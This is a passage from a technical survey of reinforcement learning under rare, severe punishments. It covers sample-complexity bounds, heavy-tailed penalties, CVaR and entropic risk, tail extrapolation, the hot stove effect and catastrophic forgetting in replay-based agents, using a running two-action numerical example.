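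A longer horizon magnifies errors. Suppose the agent chooses between the safe and the risky action at every step. Always taking the risky action is worth −100, and an error of 0.01 in its average reward becomes an error of 1 in its value. Keeping the standard error of that value at 0.5 takes 160 million tries instead of 16,000. Ranking the two courses of action is no harder than before, though, because the difference between their values has also grown a hundredfold.

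The standard theoretical results cover a learner with a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. They are minimax results, meaning that they give the number of samples needed for the hardest task in a class. Azar and colleagues considered tasks with rewards between 0 and 1. Their learner draws the same number of next states for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from these samples, and computes the values that would be correct if the estimates were exact. With S states and A actions, it estimates every value to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a total number of samples of the order of

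SA log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Azar and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could improve on this by more than a constant factor. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 proof of that lower bound. They prove a replacement bound for learners that decide in advance how many samples to draw for each state and action. They also show that the same number of samples is enough to find a policy within ε of the best.

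The dependence on ε is the same as for a single action, but the cube of the horizon is new, and a rare loss explains it. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and at each step the agent has a 1 per cent chance of falling out of it and receiving no reward from then on. With γ = 0.99, the state is worth about 50, and a fall loses nearly all of that. If the learner estimates the chance of falling at 0.9 per cent, it overestimates the state's value by 2.6. Estimating the value with a standard error of 1 takes about 62,000 samples from this one state.

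Now make the horizon ten times as long, with γ = 0.999 and a 0.1 per cent chance of falling. The fall is ten times rarer and costs ten times as much, which by the scaling for single actions requires ten times as many samples. The error made at each step also counts over ten times as many steps, which requires another hundred times as many. The total is about 62 million. Azar and colleagues built their hardest tasks on this principle, from states that usually lead back to themselves, so that a small error in a transition probability propagates. (If the permitted error grows in step with the values, from 1 in 50 to 10 in 500, the longer horizon costs only ten times as many samples.)

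The proof uses variance at the same point as in the single-action case. Before Azar and colleagues, the best bound on the number of samples this kind of learner needs grew with the fourth power of the horizon. That bound can be derived from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows the value of the next state to vary over its whole range at every step, from 0 to 100 when γ = 0.99. The total reward also lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 10,000. This variance is a discounted sum of contributions from the individual steps, as *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) derives from the law of total variance. Spread over 100 steps, the average contribution is about 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 per step instead of the 100 that Hoeffding's inequality allows. Bernstein's inequality can use this smaller standard deviation,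 which makes the accumulated error ten times smaller and the number of samples a hundred times smaller.

These formulas establish how the number of samples needed grows, but they predict that number poorly for any particular task. Suppose a task has 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, and the policy must be within 1 of the best with 95 per cent probability. With the constants that Zurek and Chen prove, about 17 trillion samples are enough, and fewer than about 112,000 are too few for some task in the class. The two bounds match "up to constant factors", but here they differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

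The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 also hides how much a severe punishment raises the number of samples needed. Dividing every reward by 2,000 makes the running example satisfy the assumption, but it also divides the permitted error by 2,000, which multiplies the number of samples the guarantee requires by 2,000², or four million. As with Hoeffding's inequality, most of this increase covers tasks in which severe punishments are common.

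Bounds that depend on the individual task can be much tighter. *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning* (Pananjady and Wainwright, 2019) studies the narrower problem of estimating the value of a fixed policy. Its bound is tighter because it uses the actual variance of the next state's value. For a simple task with three states, no reward noise and γ = 0.99, it requires 100 times fewer samples than the minimax result and 10,000 times fewer than bounds from older proof methods.

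When rewards are random, the sample bound assumes that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with some chosen standard deviation. The risky action meets this condition only if that standard deviation is set to about 540, although its true standard deviation is 63, so the bound requires about 70 times too many samples. Modelling the punishment as a transition removes this problem. The risky action then leads, with probability 0.001, to a crash state with a fixed penalty. The learner faces the same risk, but the bound now uses the variance of the next state's value.

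The number of states and actions matters because the learner has to sample each combination and has to be right about all of them at once. The second requirement is the source of the logarithm. With 1,000 independent risky actions like the one in the example, Bernstein's inequality would require about 393,000 tries of each, up from 137,000 for one, to estimate all of them to within 0.5 with 95 per cent probability.

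Sampling is easier with a generative model than it is for most agents, which have to reach a state before they can try an action there. For this online setting, *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) gives a lower bound of the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, where H is the fixed length of an episode. The cube has a different origin here. Total rewards can be as large as H, which accounts for H², and the third factor arises because the transition probabilities may differ at every step, so the learner has H times as many of them to learn. In the hardest tasks, a single action in one state at one step slightly raises the chance of a good outcome, and the learner has to find it.

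For a fixed policy, variance also limits how accurate a better algorithm's estimates could be. *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites lower bounds on the error of any procedure that estimates values from a given number of simulated samples. The bounds depend on the variance of the sum of one sampled reward and the discounted value of the sampled next state. In the two-action example, this variance is 3,996. A learner can get below the resulting error only by using other information or by sampling punishments more often than they naturally occur.

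## Penalties of unpredictable size and measures of tail risk

In the running example, every punishment is exactly 2,000, so an agent can learn the size of all of them from the first, but most real losses vary. A skid on an icy road may dent a bumper or kill the driver, and an agent that has had ten skids that only dented the bumper still knows little about the average loss from a skid. The problem is worst when rare, very large losses account for a large share of the average.

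### Heavy-tailed penalties

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are common enough to dominate averages. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability of a penalty larger than x falls as a fixed power of x. Suppose that the risky action still leads to a punishment with probability 0.001, but that the penalty L now follows

P(L > x) = (667 / x)^1.5 for every x above 667.

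Half of the penalties are below about 1,060, but the mean is still 2,000, so the risky action is still worth −1. The share of penalties larger than x falls by a factor of 2.8 each time x doubles, however large x is. Under a bell curve, that factor would grow with x, so very large penalties would soon become negligible.

A power law with exponent a has a finite mean if a is above 1 and a finite variance if a is above 2. Here a is 1.5, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The contribution of penalties below a given limit to the average squared penalty grows without bound, roughly as the square root of that limit.

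None of the sample-size formulas for a fixed penalty work here, because each contains the variance, the range or both. A learner might not notice, since any actual sample has a finite standard deviation and the calculated standard error looks normal. But the standard deviation keeps rising as larger penalties arrive. The sample average still converges on −1, which requires only a finite mean, but its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n rather than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many tries, and reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many.

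If punishments are ranked by size, the top fraction q contributes a share q^(1/3) of the expected penalty. One punishment in 1,000 is larger than about 67,000. Punishments this large occur only once in a million tries but contribute a tenth of the expected penalty. In 16,000 tries, which were enough for a standard error of 0.5 when the penalty was fixed, the agent expects 16 punishments. On average, only one of these comes from the largest sixteenth of punishments, which contributes 40 per cent of the expected penalty.

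Real losses are limited. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and a simulator's code caps the penalty. A cap makes the variance finite, but the variance can still be large. If no penalty can exceed one million, reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes about 270,000 tries. Raising the cap to 100 million increases that to about 2.7 million tries, although the expected penalty stays nearly the same. The number of tries needed therefore depends on a cap that the agent will almost certainly never reach in training.

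### Truncated means and median-of-means

Statisticians have designed estimators that are less sensitive to extreme values than the sample average. The truncated mean replaces every reward larger in size than a threshold B with 0 and averages the result. If the average squared reward is at most u, this shifts the mean by at most u/B. A higher threshold reduces that shift but increases the range term in Bernstein's inequality, which is of the order of B ln(1/δ)/n. Setting the two equal gives

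B = √(un / ln(1/δ)),

so the threshold rises as data accumulate. For the risky action with its fixed penalty, u is about 3,997. At 95 per cent confidence the threshold stays below the size of the punishment until about 3,000 tries, and until then the estimator deletes every punishment and returns about +1. This is also the number of tries needed for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the punishment at all, because u is close to pL² and the threshold therefore reaches L when n reaches ln(1/δ)/p.

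Median-of-means divides the n tries into k blocks of equal length b, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Chebyshev's inequality implies that one block's average misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√b with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do, which happens with probability at most e^(−k/8), so 8 ln(1/δ) blocks are enough to keep the probability of such a miss below δ. To estimate the risky action's value to within 0.5 with 99.9 per cent confidence, this guarantee requires 56 blocks of about 64,000 tries, or 3.6 million tries in all. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the ordinary average with the same knowledge of the variance, requires 16 million.

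A similar argument works when the variance is infinite but the average of |reward|^(1+η) is finite for some η between 0 and 1. The error is then on the order of (ln(1/δ)/n)^(η/(1+η)). For the power-law penalties, η can be anything below 0.5, so the error still shrinks no faster than about the cube-root rate. But the estimate is more reliable than the ordinary average, which one enormous penalty can ruin and whose error grows by far more than a logarithmic factor as δ shrinks.

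These guarantees matter most for bandits, tasks with several actions and no states in which the learner has to earn reward while it learns. A common strategy is to take the action with the highest plausible mean, given its estimate and margin of error. With a robust estimator and a finite variance σ², the number of times the learner takes an action whose mean is Δ below the best is on the order of σ² ln T / Δ² in T decisions. This number grows logarithmically with T, as it does for bounded rewards. It still does when the variance is infinite, but it depends more steeply on Δ (roughly 1/Δ³ for the power-law penalties). The learner also has to know a bound on the variance, or on the corresponding average, before it starts. In the running example σ²/Δ² is 3,996, so apart from constant factors the guarantee allows about 55,000 tries of the risky action in a million decisions, and about 55 of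 those tries would be punished.

With less data, the robustness of median-of-means is harmful here. A block of fewer than 693 tries will more likely than not contain no punishment and average exactly +1, so the median of the block averages is usually +1. Suppose an agent divides 50,000 tries into 100 blocks of 500. It has met about 50 punishments, and the ordinary average would have the wrong sign less than once in 10,000 runs, but median-of-means returns +1 in about 98 per cent of runs. Adding more blocks of the same length makes this outcome more likely. Longer blocks give the right sign, but the estimate can still be far from the true mean. With many blocks of 1,600 tries, the estimate is usually −0.25.

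This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows an error of 5.7 for blocks of 500 tries. But a robust estimator limits the influence of a few extreme observations, and in this example those observations are the only evidence against the risky action.

### Expected reward, CVaR and entropic risk

If the largest losses matter most, an agent could pursue a goal that gives them more weight. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within the worst given fraction τ of cases. As long as τ is at least 0.001, the worst cases include every punishment, and the CVaR of the risky action with its fixed penalty is

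1 − 2/τ.

The risky action's CVaR is −39 for the worst 5 per cent of tries and −199 for the worst 1 per cent, while the safe action's is 0.

Entropic risk weights outcomes exponentially. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, define it for a random reward X as

−(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)],

where E denotes the expected value and a larger β means more aversion to risk. As β approaches 0 this becomes the expected reward. For the risky action it is about −5.4 at β = 0.001 and about −1,300 at β = 0.01. With uncapped power-law penalties it is minus infinity for every positive β, because the exponential grows faster than any power law declines. CVaR remains finite as long as the mean does.

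Optimizing either measure instead of expected reward changes the goal. If the penalty were 500, the risky action would have an expected reward of +0.5 but a CVaR of −9 at the 5 per cent level, so the best action would depend on which of the two was being maximized. In the running example, the same action is best under both goals, so comparing them shows how changing the goal affects learning.

Until the first punishment, using a measure of tail risk makes no difference, because the estimated mean, CVaR and entropic risk are all +1. After that, CVaR has an advantage. At the 5 per cent level, a single punishment makes the CVaR estimate negative if there have been up to 40,000 tries, but makes the sample average negative only if there have been up to 2,000. After 4,000 tries, the CVaR estimate favours the risky action in 1.8 per cent of runs, and the sample average does so in 9 per cent. After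 1,000 tries, the two are wrong equally often, because both favour the risky action only in runs without a punishment.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory estimates the frequency of very large losses from the pattern of smaller ones. One picks a threshold and looks only at the excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed it. For a broad class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

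P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s stretches the distribution, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. A power law with exponent a has ξ = 1/a. The mean is therefore finite if ξ is below 1, and the variance is finite if ξ is below 1/2.

The power-law penalties have shape ξ = 2/3. Among 1,000 punishments, about 100 exceed 3,100, and the largest is typically around 67,000. With the correct shape and scale, the formula puts the penalty exceeded by one punishment in 100,000 at about 1.4 million, which is correct and far larger than any penalty in the data. With the same scale but a fitted shape of 1/2, it would give about 410,000. The error in the estimate caused by a small error in the shape grows quickly as the formula extrapolates further beyond the data.

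Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, describe a compromise in choosing the threshold. Raising it improves the formula's approximation of the excesses but leaves fewer of them to fit. Any threshold still requires the main assumption that unseen losses continue the pattern of the observed ones. Losses from dented bumpers, for example, are informative about losses from fatal crashes only if both belong to the same tail. If every punishment is 2,000, there is no pattern to continue, and the formula that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use for the shape fails because it divides by the variance of the excesses, which is zero. A record without punishments contains no excesses to fit.

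In 2023, NS and colleagues applied the theory to an actor-critic agent, which trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. Their critic represented the whole distribution of future reward, and they replaced the worst 4 per cent of it with a fitted Pareto tail. The agent maximised the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent. In three simulated walking and running tasks, an agent that entered a forbidden region, by running too fast or leaning too far, lost 30 or 50 points with probability 0.05 per step.

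The trained agents spent 3 to 4 per cent of their steps in the forbidden region, against 11 to 56 per cent for three risk-averse algorithms without the fitted tail. In one task this caution left them with a total reward of 173, compared with 588 for the best competitor. Moving the threshold for the fitted tail from the worst 4 per cent of the distribution to the worst 10 per cent raised the share of forbidden steps in the running task from 3 to 35 per cent.

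These penalties were not rare in the sense of the running example. An agent that spent a tenth of its 100,000 training steps in the forbidden region would have received about 500 of them. The algorithm also fitted the tail to samples from the critic's estimates, so the fit could smooth what the critic had learned but not add observations.

The option-hedging method of Davar and colleagues had to re-estimate the risk separately for every policy parameter. Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended it to neural networks by rewriting the tail estimate so that one standard gradient calculation covers all the parameters. Their agent hedges an option on a share whose price occasionally jumps, and is trained to minimise the average hedging loss in the worst 0.1 per cent of cases. They compared it with an otherwise identical agent that estimated this average directly from the worst simulated losses. With 50,000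 simulated price paths, the direct estimate uses only 50 losses, while their method fits the tail to between 500 and 10,000, depending on the threshold.

On 100,000 new paths the two agents performed almost equally, with the same mean error of −1.31 (a gain) and largest losses of 50 and 49. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested both on 3,000 paths from the 0.1 per cent of market outcomes with the highest option payoffs. The agent using the direct estimate had a mean loss of 17.5 and a largest loss of 114, compared with 10.0 and 84 for the agent using the fitted tail. The fitted tail kept its advantage for training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths, although neither agent clearly improved with more data.

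The result is encouraging but narrower than it looks. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted tail reduced the CVaR faster at first, but after about 20 passes through the data the two methods were level on the very quantity they were minimising. The large difference appears only on scenarios selected for their severity, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading it as an equal reduction in overall risk. Jumps were also well represented in training, since about one path in 40 contained one. And their way of estimating the shape always gives a value below 1/2, so it could not have recognised a tail with infinite variance such as the power law above. (Extrapolation to rare language-model outputs belongs to the later section on learning about a punishment before it occurs.)

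### The cost of risk aversion in samples

Mortensen and Talebi derived bounds for agents that can query a simulator in any state and that apply the risk measure afresh at every step. For CVaR, they cite an upper bound on the number of samples of the order of

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴τ²)

and prove a lower bound that also grows as 1/τ² but has a weaker dependence on the horizon. Moving from the worst 5 per cent of cases to the worst 1 per cent would therefore take 25 times as many samples.

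The running example shows the same growth. Its expected penalty of 2 becomes 2/τ in the CVaR, so any error in estimating it is also multiplied by 1/τ. Keeping the standard error at 0.5 takes 16,000 tries for the mean and 6.4 million for the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent. But this calculation holds the punishment's probability fixed. For a single decision with rewards in a known range, the hardest case at each τ has a punishment probability close to τ, and the number of tries needed grows only as 1/τ. An earlier lower bound for whole tasks also grows as 1/τ. The second factor of 1/τ in the new bound must therefore come from the sequence of decisions, and it rests on Mortensen and Talebi's proof.

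Optimizing entropic risk can take much more data. Essakine and Vernade prove that the number of episodes must grow as e^(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode, and they give an algorithm that matches this up to smaller factors. The exponential is about 22,000 when |β|G is 10 and about 485 million when it is 20. In their hardest tasks for a risk-averse agent, failure has a probability of about e^(−|β|H), where H is the length of the episode. The agent has to estimate this probability even though it rarely sees a failure, because the objective increases the weight of failure by about as much as its rarity reduces it.

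At the extreme, an agent could judge each action by its worst possible outcome. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no algorithm can learn this goal from any fixed number of samples. Their proof compares a task in which an action always leads to a good state with one in which it occasionally fails, much like the earlier comparison of the harmless and punishing worlds. The worst-case values of the two tasks remain far apart however rare the failure is, and for any number of samples, the failure can be rare enough that it probably won't appear in them. With expected reward or CVaR, a punishment of fixed size can be too rare to matter, but with a worst-case goal, the risky action has a value of −1,999 whether the punishment follows once in 1,000 tries or once in a trillion.

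### Blindness to success

Risk-averse training can also waste data. A common way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and update the policy using only the fraction α with the lowest returns. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can make the agent miss good strategies, an effect they call "blindness to success".

Their example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard imposes a penalty that varies in size and averages 32 points. The short route has the higher average reward, but a longer route around the zone has the better CVaR. Early in training, few episodes reach the target by the long route. The training method discards those episodes because they are among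 the best in the batch, so the agent never learns the long route, even though it is being trained to maximise CVaR.

In the standard method, an episode's influence on the policy is proportional to the gap between its total reward and the cut-off for the worst fraction α of episodes. If more than a fraction α of episodes share the lowest total, the cut-off equals that total. The worst episodes then have a gap of zero, the method excludes the rest, and learning stops. At one stage in the maze, 90 per cent of episodes met neither the target nor the guard and earned the same low total. If a fraction β > α of episodes shares the lowest total, the probability that any of n successive batches of N episodes changes the policy is at most n·e^(−2N(β−α)²). With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and batches of 400, this bound is below one in ten million even for a million batches.

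The two-action example has a worse version of this problem. Suppose a batch contains no punishment, so every risky try earned +1 and every safe try earned 0. The safe tries are then the worst results. If they make up more than 5 per cent of the batch, the cut-off for the worst 5 per cent is 0 and the agent learns nothing. If they make up less than that, the cut-off is +1 and the update makes the safe action even rarer, although the training is meant to encourage caution.

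Greenberg and colleagues begin training with α = 1, which uses every episode, and gradually lower it to the intended level. They also sample difficult conditions more often, which requires some control over the environment. Their agent learned the long route, which the standard method failed to learn.

### Return distributions stored as particles

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of total future reward instead of only its mean. An agent could in principle compute any measure of risk from this estimate, but it has to store the distribution in a finite form. One common form is a set of M particles, each a possible total with probability 1/M.

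Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the probability M equal particles assign to any event is a multiple of 1/M, so they cannot represent a catastrophe with a probability below 1/M, whatever method trains them. With 128 particles, the smallest probability above zero is about 0.0078. The estimated value of the risky action is +1 if no particle represents the example's punishment and −14.6 if one particle does. A particle at −255 would give the correct mean of −1, but it would represent an outcome that never occurs. Representing the example exactly takes 1,000 particles.

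Haußmann and Kandemir's alternative learns a smooth density, which can assign any probability to a region, and draws 100,000 samples from it to estimate risk. They tested it on a short chain of states in which a risky first action leads to catastrophe with probability 0.002, 0.005 or 0.01, either at once or two steps later. It was more accurate than methods with the same number of particles, 128, in all 60 comparisons on rare events. It was also more accurate in 40 of the 60 comparisons with methods that used 512 particles and needed comparable computation. For a catastrophe of probability 0.005 two steps away, it typically estimated the probability to within 20 per cent, while the 128-particle methods were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

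Using more particles solves part of the problem. The particle methods needed about 10/p particles to locate the catastrophe, or about 2,000 here. With 2,048, the best of them estimated the average of the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes with an error of 0.30, compared with 6.9 for the density, but its estimate of the catastrophe's probability was still less accurate than the density's.

The density method also requires losses that vary in size. It failed on a resource-gathering task in which totals take only a few fixed values and the rare event is the agent's death, and it would probably fail with a fixed penalty of 2,000 too. Haußmann and Kandemir did better on that task with particles that they reassigned at every update. With 128 particles, an event of probability 0.005 corresponds to 0.64 of a particle, so it received one particle in some updates and none in others, and its estimated probability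 averaged 0.0053 over time. In the running example, this scheme would give the risky action the correct value of −1 on average, but the estimate would be +1 about 87 per cent of the time and −14.6 otherwise.

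## How value estimates change after a rare punishment

An estimate can be right on average and still be wrong almost all the time. The most common way of learning values produces such estimates after a rare punishment. The agent does not store its past rewards. It keeps one number V for each action and, after each try, moves it part of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

V ← V + α(r − V).

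The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far V moves. (Temporal-difference learning uses the same rule but adds the estimated value of the next state to r.)

Take the risky action with α = 0.1. Each unpunished try closes a tenth of the gap between V and +1, so V soon settles near +1. Then a punishment brings a reward of −1,999, and V drops to

1 + 0.1 × (−1,999 − 1) = −199.

The true value is −1, so the estimate has gone from 2 too high to 198 too low. After k further tries without a punishment, it is

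V = 1 − 200 × 0.9^k,

which is positive again from the 51st try on. If the agent keeps taking the risky action whatever its estimate, V is positive whenever the last 51 tries brought no punishment. The probability of that is 0.999^51, or about 95 per cent. Over a long run V does average −1, but it spends 93 per cent of the time above +0.9 and makes up the difference in short, deep drops.

### The learning rate as memory

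Applying the rule repeatedly makes V a weighted average of all past rewards, in which the reward from k tries ago has weight α(1 − α)^k. Recent rewards count most, and the weights of older ones shrink faster when α is larger. V has the same typical error as an ordinary average over (2 − α)/α tries, which is 19 tries for α = 0.1 and 1,999 for α = 0.001. The following table assumes that V is at +1 when the punishment arrives and that the agent keeps taking the risky action.

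| Learning rate α | V just after the punishment | Unpunished tries until V is positive | Typical error of V in the long run | Share of the time V is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −199 | 51 | 14.5 | 95% |
| 0.01 | −19 | 299 | 4.5 | 74% |
| 0.001 | −1 | 693 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 0.0001 | +0.8 | none needed | 0.45 | under 1% |

With α = 0.001, one punishment moves V from +1 to exactly the right value, but V then drifts back up and has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. With α = 0.0001, V rarely has the wrong sign in the long run, but if it starts at +1, it takes about 6,900 tries, including about seven punishments, before the expected value of V falls below 0.

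A true running average uses α = 1/n at the nth try, which gives every reward the same weight. Its error keeps shrinking with more tries, but it becomes very slow to respond to change. Suppose that after 100,000 tries the punishments stop for good and the risky action becomes worth +1. The running average is then about −1 and takes another 100,000 tries to reach 0. With a constant α = 0.001, an estimate starting from −1 takes 693 tries. Such changes are normal in reinforcement learning even when the environment stays the same, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the agent's policy changes as it learns. This is a reason to keep α constant and accept the resulting error.

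### The hot stove effect

Most agents use their value estimates to choose actions. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. Before the first punishment, V is +1 for the risky action and the estimate for the safe action is 0, so the agent repeats the risky action, on average for 1,000 tries. The punishment then lowers V to −199, and the agent switches to the safe action. V stays at −199 forever, because only further tries of the risky action could change it.

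In the running example, the agent makes the right choice, but its estimate is very inaccurate. If the penalty were 500, the first punishment would lower V to −49, and the agent would permanently give up a profitable action. A running average would not reliably prevent this, because a punishment before the 500th try would make the average negative, and 39 per cent of agents would be punished that early.

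In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. They show that any process that repeats what has succeeded is biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad.

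The effect also occurs when a learner samples an option less often instead of avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all its draws is −0.14, and 59 per cent of learners end with an average below 0. This happens because ten new draws dilute a lucky start more than one new draw dilutes an unlucky start. Denrell proves that the final average is too low in expectation for any payoff distribution, as long as a better first impression leads to more draws. The same holds for an estimate updated with a constant α, if it starts at the true value.

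Denrell's result that most learners end with too low an estimate assumes a symmetric distribution, and rewards that include a rare punishment are far from symmetric. Suppose that agents try the risky action 100 times, then 1,000 more times if it looks profitable and ten more times if it does not. Their final estimates average about −2.5, below the true value of −1, as Denrell's theorem implies. But two thirds of the agents end with an estimate above −1. The average is low because of the tenth of agents who met a punishment in the first 100 tries and so made only ten more.

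Many agents also explore by sometimes taking an action that looks worse. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 takes the better-looking action in 99 per cent of its decisions and the other in 1 per cent. After a punishment, the risky action needs 51 unpunished tries before it looks better again, which takes more than 5,000 decisions. The agent then favours it for about 1,000 decisions, until the next punishment. It therefore prefers the wrong action about a sixth of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the agent that samples constantly. With a penalty of 500, exploring this rarely is harmful, because the agent spends nearly 80 per cent of its decisions avoiding an action that is worth taking.

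### Selection of lucky actions

An agent with many actions to choose from can err in the opposite direction, by overestimating an action's value. In the earlier example with 100 risky actions, about five will not have led to a punishment after 3,000 tries each. Suppose the safe action now gives a reward of +0.5. The agent estimates each unpunished action at +1, the highest possible value, so it picks one of them over the safe action, even though that risky action's true value is −1.

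More data helps, but slowly. Even after 7,600 tries of each action, an action punished only once still has an average of +0.74, and in about 35 per cent of runs at least one action looks better than the safe one. The estimate for an action named in advance would be unbiased, but the highest of 100 estimates tends to be too high because the action that has it has usually been lucky.

This seems to contradict the hot stove effect, and the statistical literature distinguishes the two. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that sample averages are too low when a learner draws more often from options that have done well, and simulates this for several standard bandit strategies. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) argues that the earlier title is misleading for practitioners, because the proof concerns one fixed option at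 one fixed time. If someone uses the data to choose an option, that option's sample average may be too high. If the data also determine when sampling stops, the bias can be positive or negative.

Sampling the chosen action again removes the selection bias, and an agent that keeps learning while it acts does this automatically. It repeats an action that has not yet been punished until the punishment comes, then switches to the next unpunished action, so it receives about one punishment per action. An agent whose training has ended does not correct its estimates.

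Q-learning also spreads the error to other states. It updates each estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, so one lucky action raises the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

### Forgetting in neural networks

When an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, the estimate for an action it avoids stays the same. A neural network stores all its estimates in the same weights, so training on other situations can change the estimate for an avoided action even if the agent never tries it again. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. It can undo the hot stove effect by leading the agent back to an action it was right to avoid.

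*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, first circulated in 2016) describes the resulting cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are neural networks trained by Q-learning. A DQN learns from random samples of a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, no new examples of it enter the buffer, and the old ones eventually drop out. The estimated value of the action that caused the catastrophe can then drift upwards until the agent tries the action again and has to relearn to avoid it.

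A larger penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty leaves the buffer with the experience. If the buffer holds one million steps and the agent trains on 32 of them after each new step, it will use a given punishment 32 times on average and then never again. Keeping every experience forever does not fully solve the problem either, as Lipton and colleagues point out, because catastrophes become a vanishingly small share of the data.

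Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a fear model, a network separate from the DQN that learns to predict whether a catastrophe is near. When a catastrophe occurs, the agent copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The agent never empties this buffer, which is practical because catastrophes are infrequent. Other states go into a safe buffer, and the fear model trains on equal numbers of states from both. When the DQN updates an estimate, it subtracts λF(s′) from the target, where F(s′) is the fear model's score between 0 and 1 for the next state, and λ is a constant chosen by the designer.

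In Adventure Seeker, a toy task built to expose the problem, the agents with intrinsic fear stopped having catastrophes within 14 runs, while ordinary DQNs kept having them. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while some agents with intrinsic fear survived for millions of steps after only a few hundred failures. In the unsuccessful runs with intrinsic fear, the fear model signaled danger five moves before the fall, too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended the danger period to 20 steps. In the Atari experiments, which treated each lost life as a catastrophe, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it earned more reward while losing lives at a similar rate. The Atari results average only three runs, and the toy-task results average five.

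Lipton and colleagues also prove that intrinsic fear reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely visits dangerous states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy visits a dangerous state. This condition can fail when punishments are rare. Suppose the risky action leads to a road where a crash follows with probability 0.001, and the road is the only dangerous state. After the first crash, the danger buffer contains only the road. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this buffer, so the road's score is at least 0.5, however rare crashes are. The choice of λ then largely determines whether the agent takes the road. This is harmless if the penalty for a crash is 2,000, but if it is 500, the best policy always takes the road and the guarantee is useless.

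The method also requires someone to tell the agent which outcomes are catastrophes, and there has to be some warning before one happens. Lipton and colleagues expect it to suit a car, which cannot hit a pedestrian in the next second if none is nearby, but think it might fail where a single action in any state can cause disaster. The method cannot help before the first catastrophe. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case with a memory network that learns danger from a few examples shown to the agent.

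Later experiments support the account of replay, though most tested ordinary skills. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, each for 500,000 steps. Cars trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that discards its data after each update, lost the first skill as soon as the second task began. Cars trained with SAC, which had a buffer of one million steps, kept that skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data had replaced half of the first task's data. When the tasks alternated at random, all the methods succeeded about as often as on each task alone, so the networks were large enough to hold all four skills.

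Protecting the network's weights helped much less. Nolle and colleagues tried Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. By the end of training, success on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without it and 76 with its best setting.

*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* tested the buffer more directly, in an agent that learns to predict its surroundings. In this 2023 experiment, an object appeared after 500,000 steps and vanished after 1.5 million. Emptying the buffer when the object vanished made the agent's predictions about it much worse, but an agent that kept a large buffer and trained more often on new situations showed no sign of forgetting.

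The drawback of old data is that it came from an old policy. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a method for training language models to recover from unsafe reasoning, therefore limits the size of its memory. It stores each failed line of reasoning up to the first unsafe step and deletes the oldest when the store is full. Because only failures enter the store, a long safe period does not push them out, though it would in an ordinary replay buffer. A rare kind of failure can still disappear if common kinds keep arriving.

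### Experiments with people

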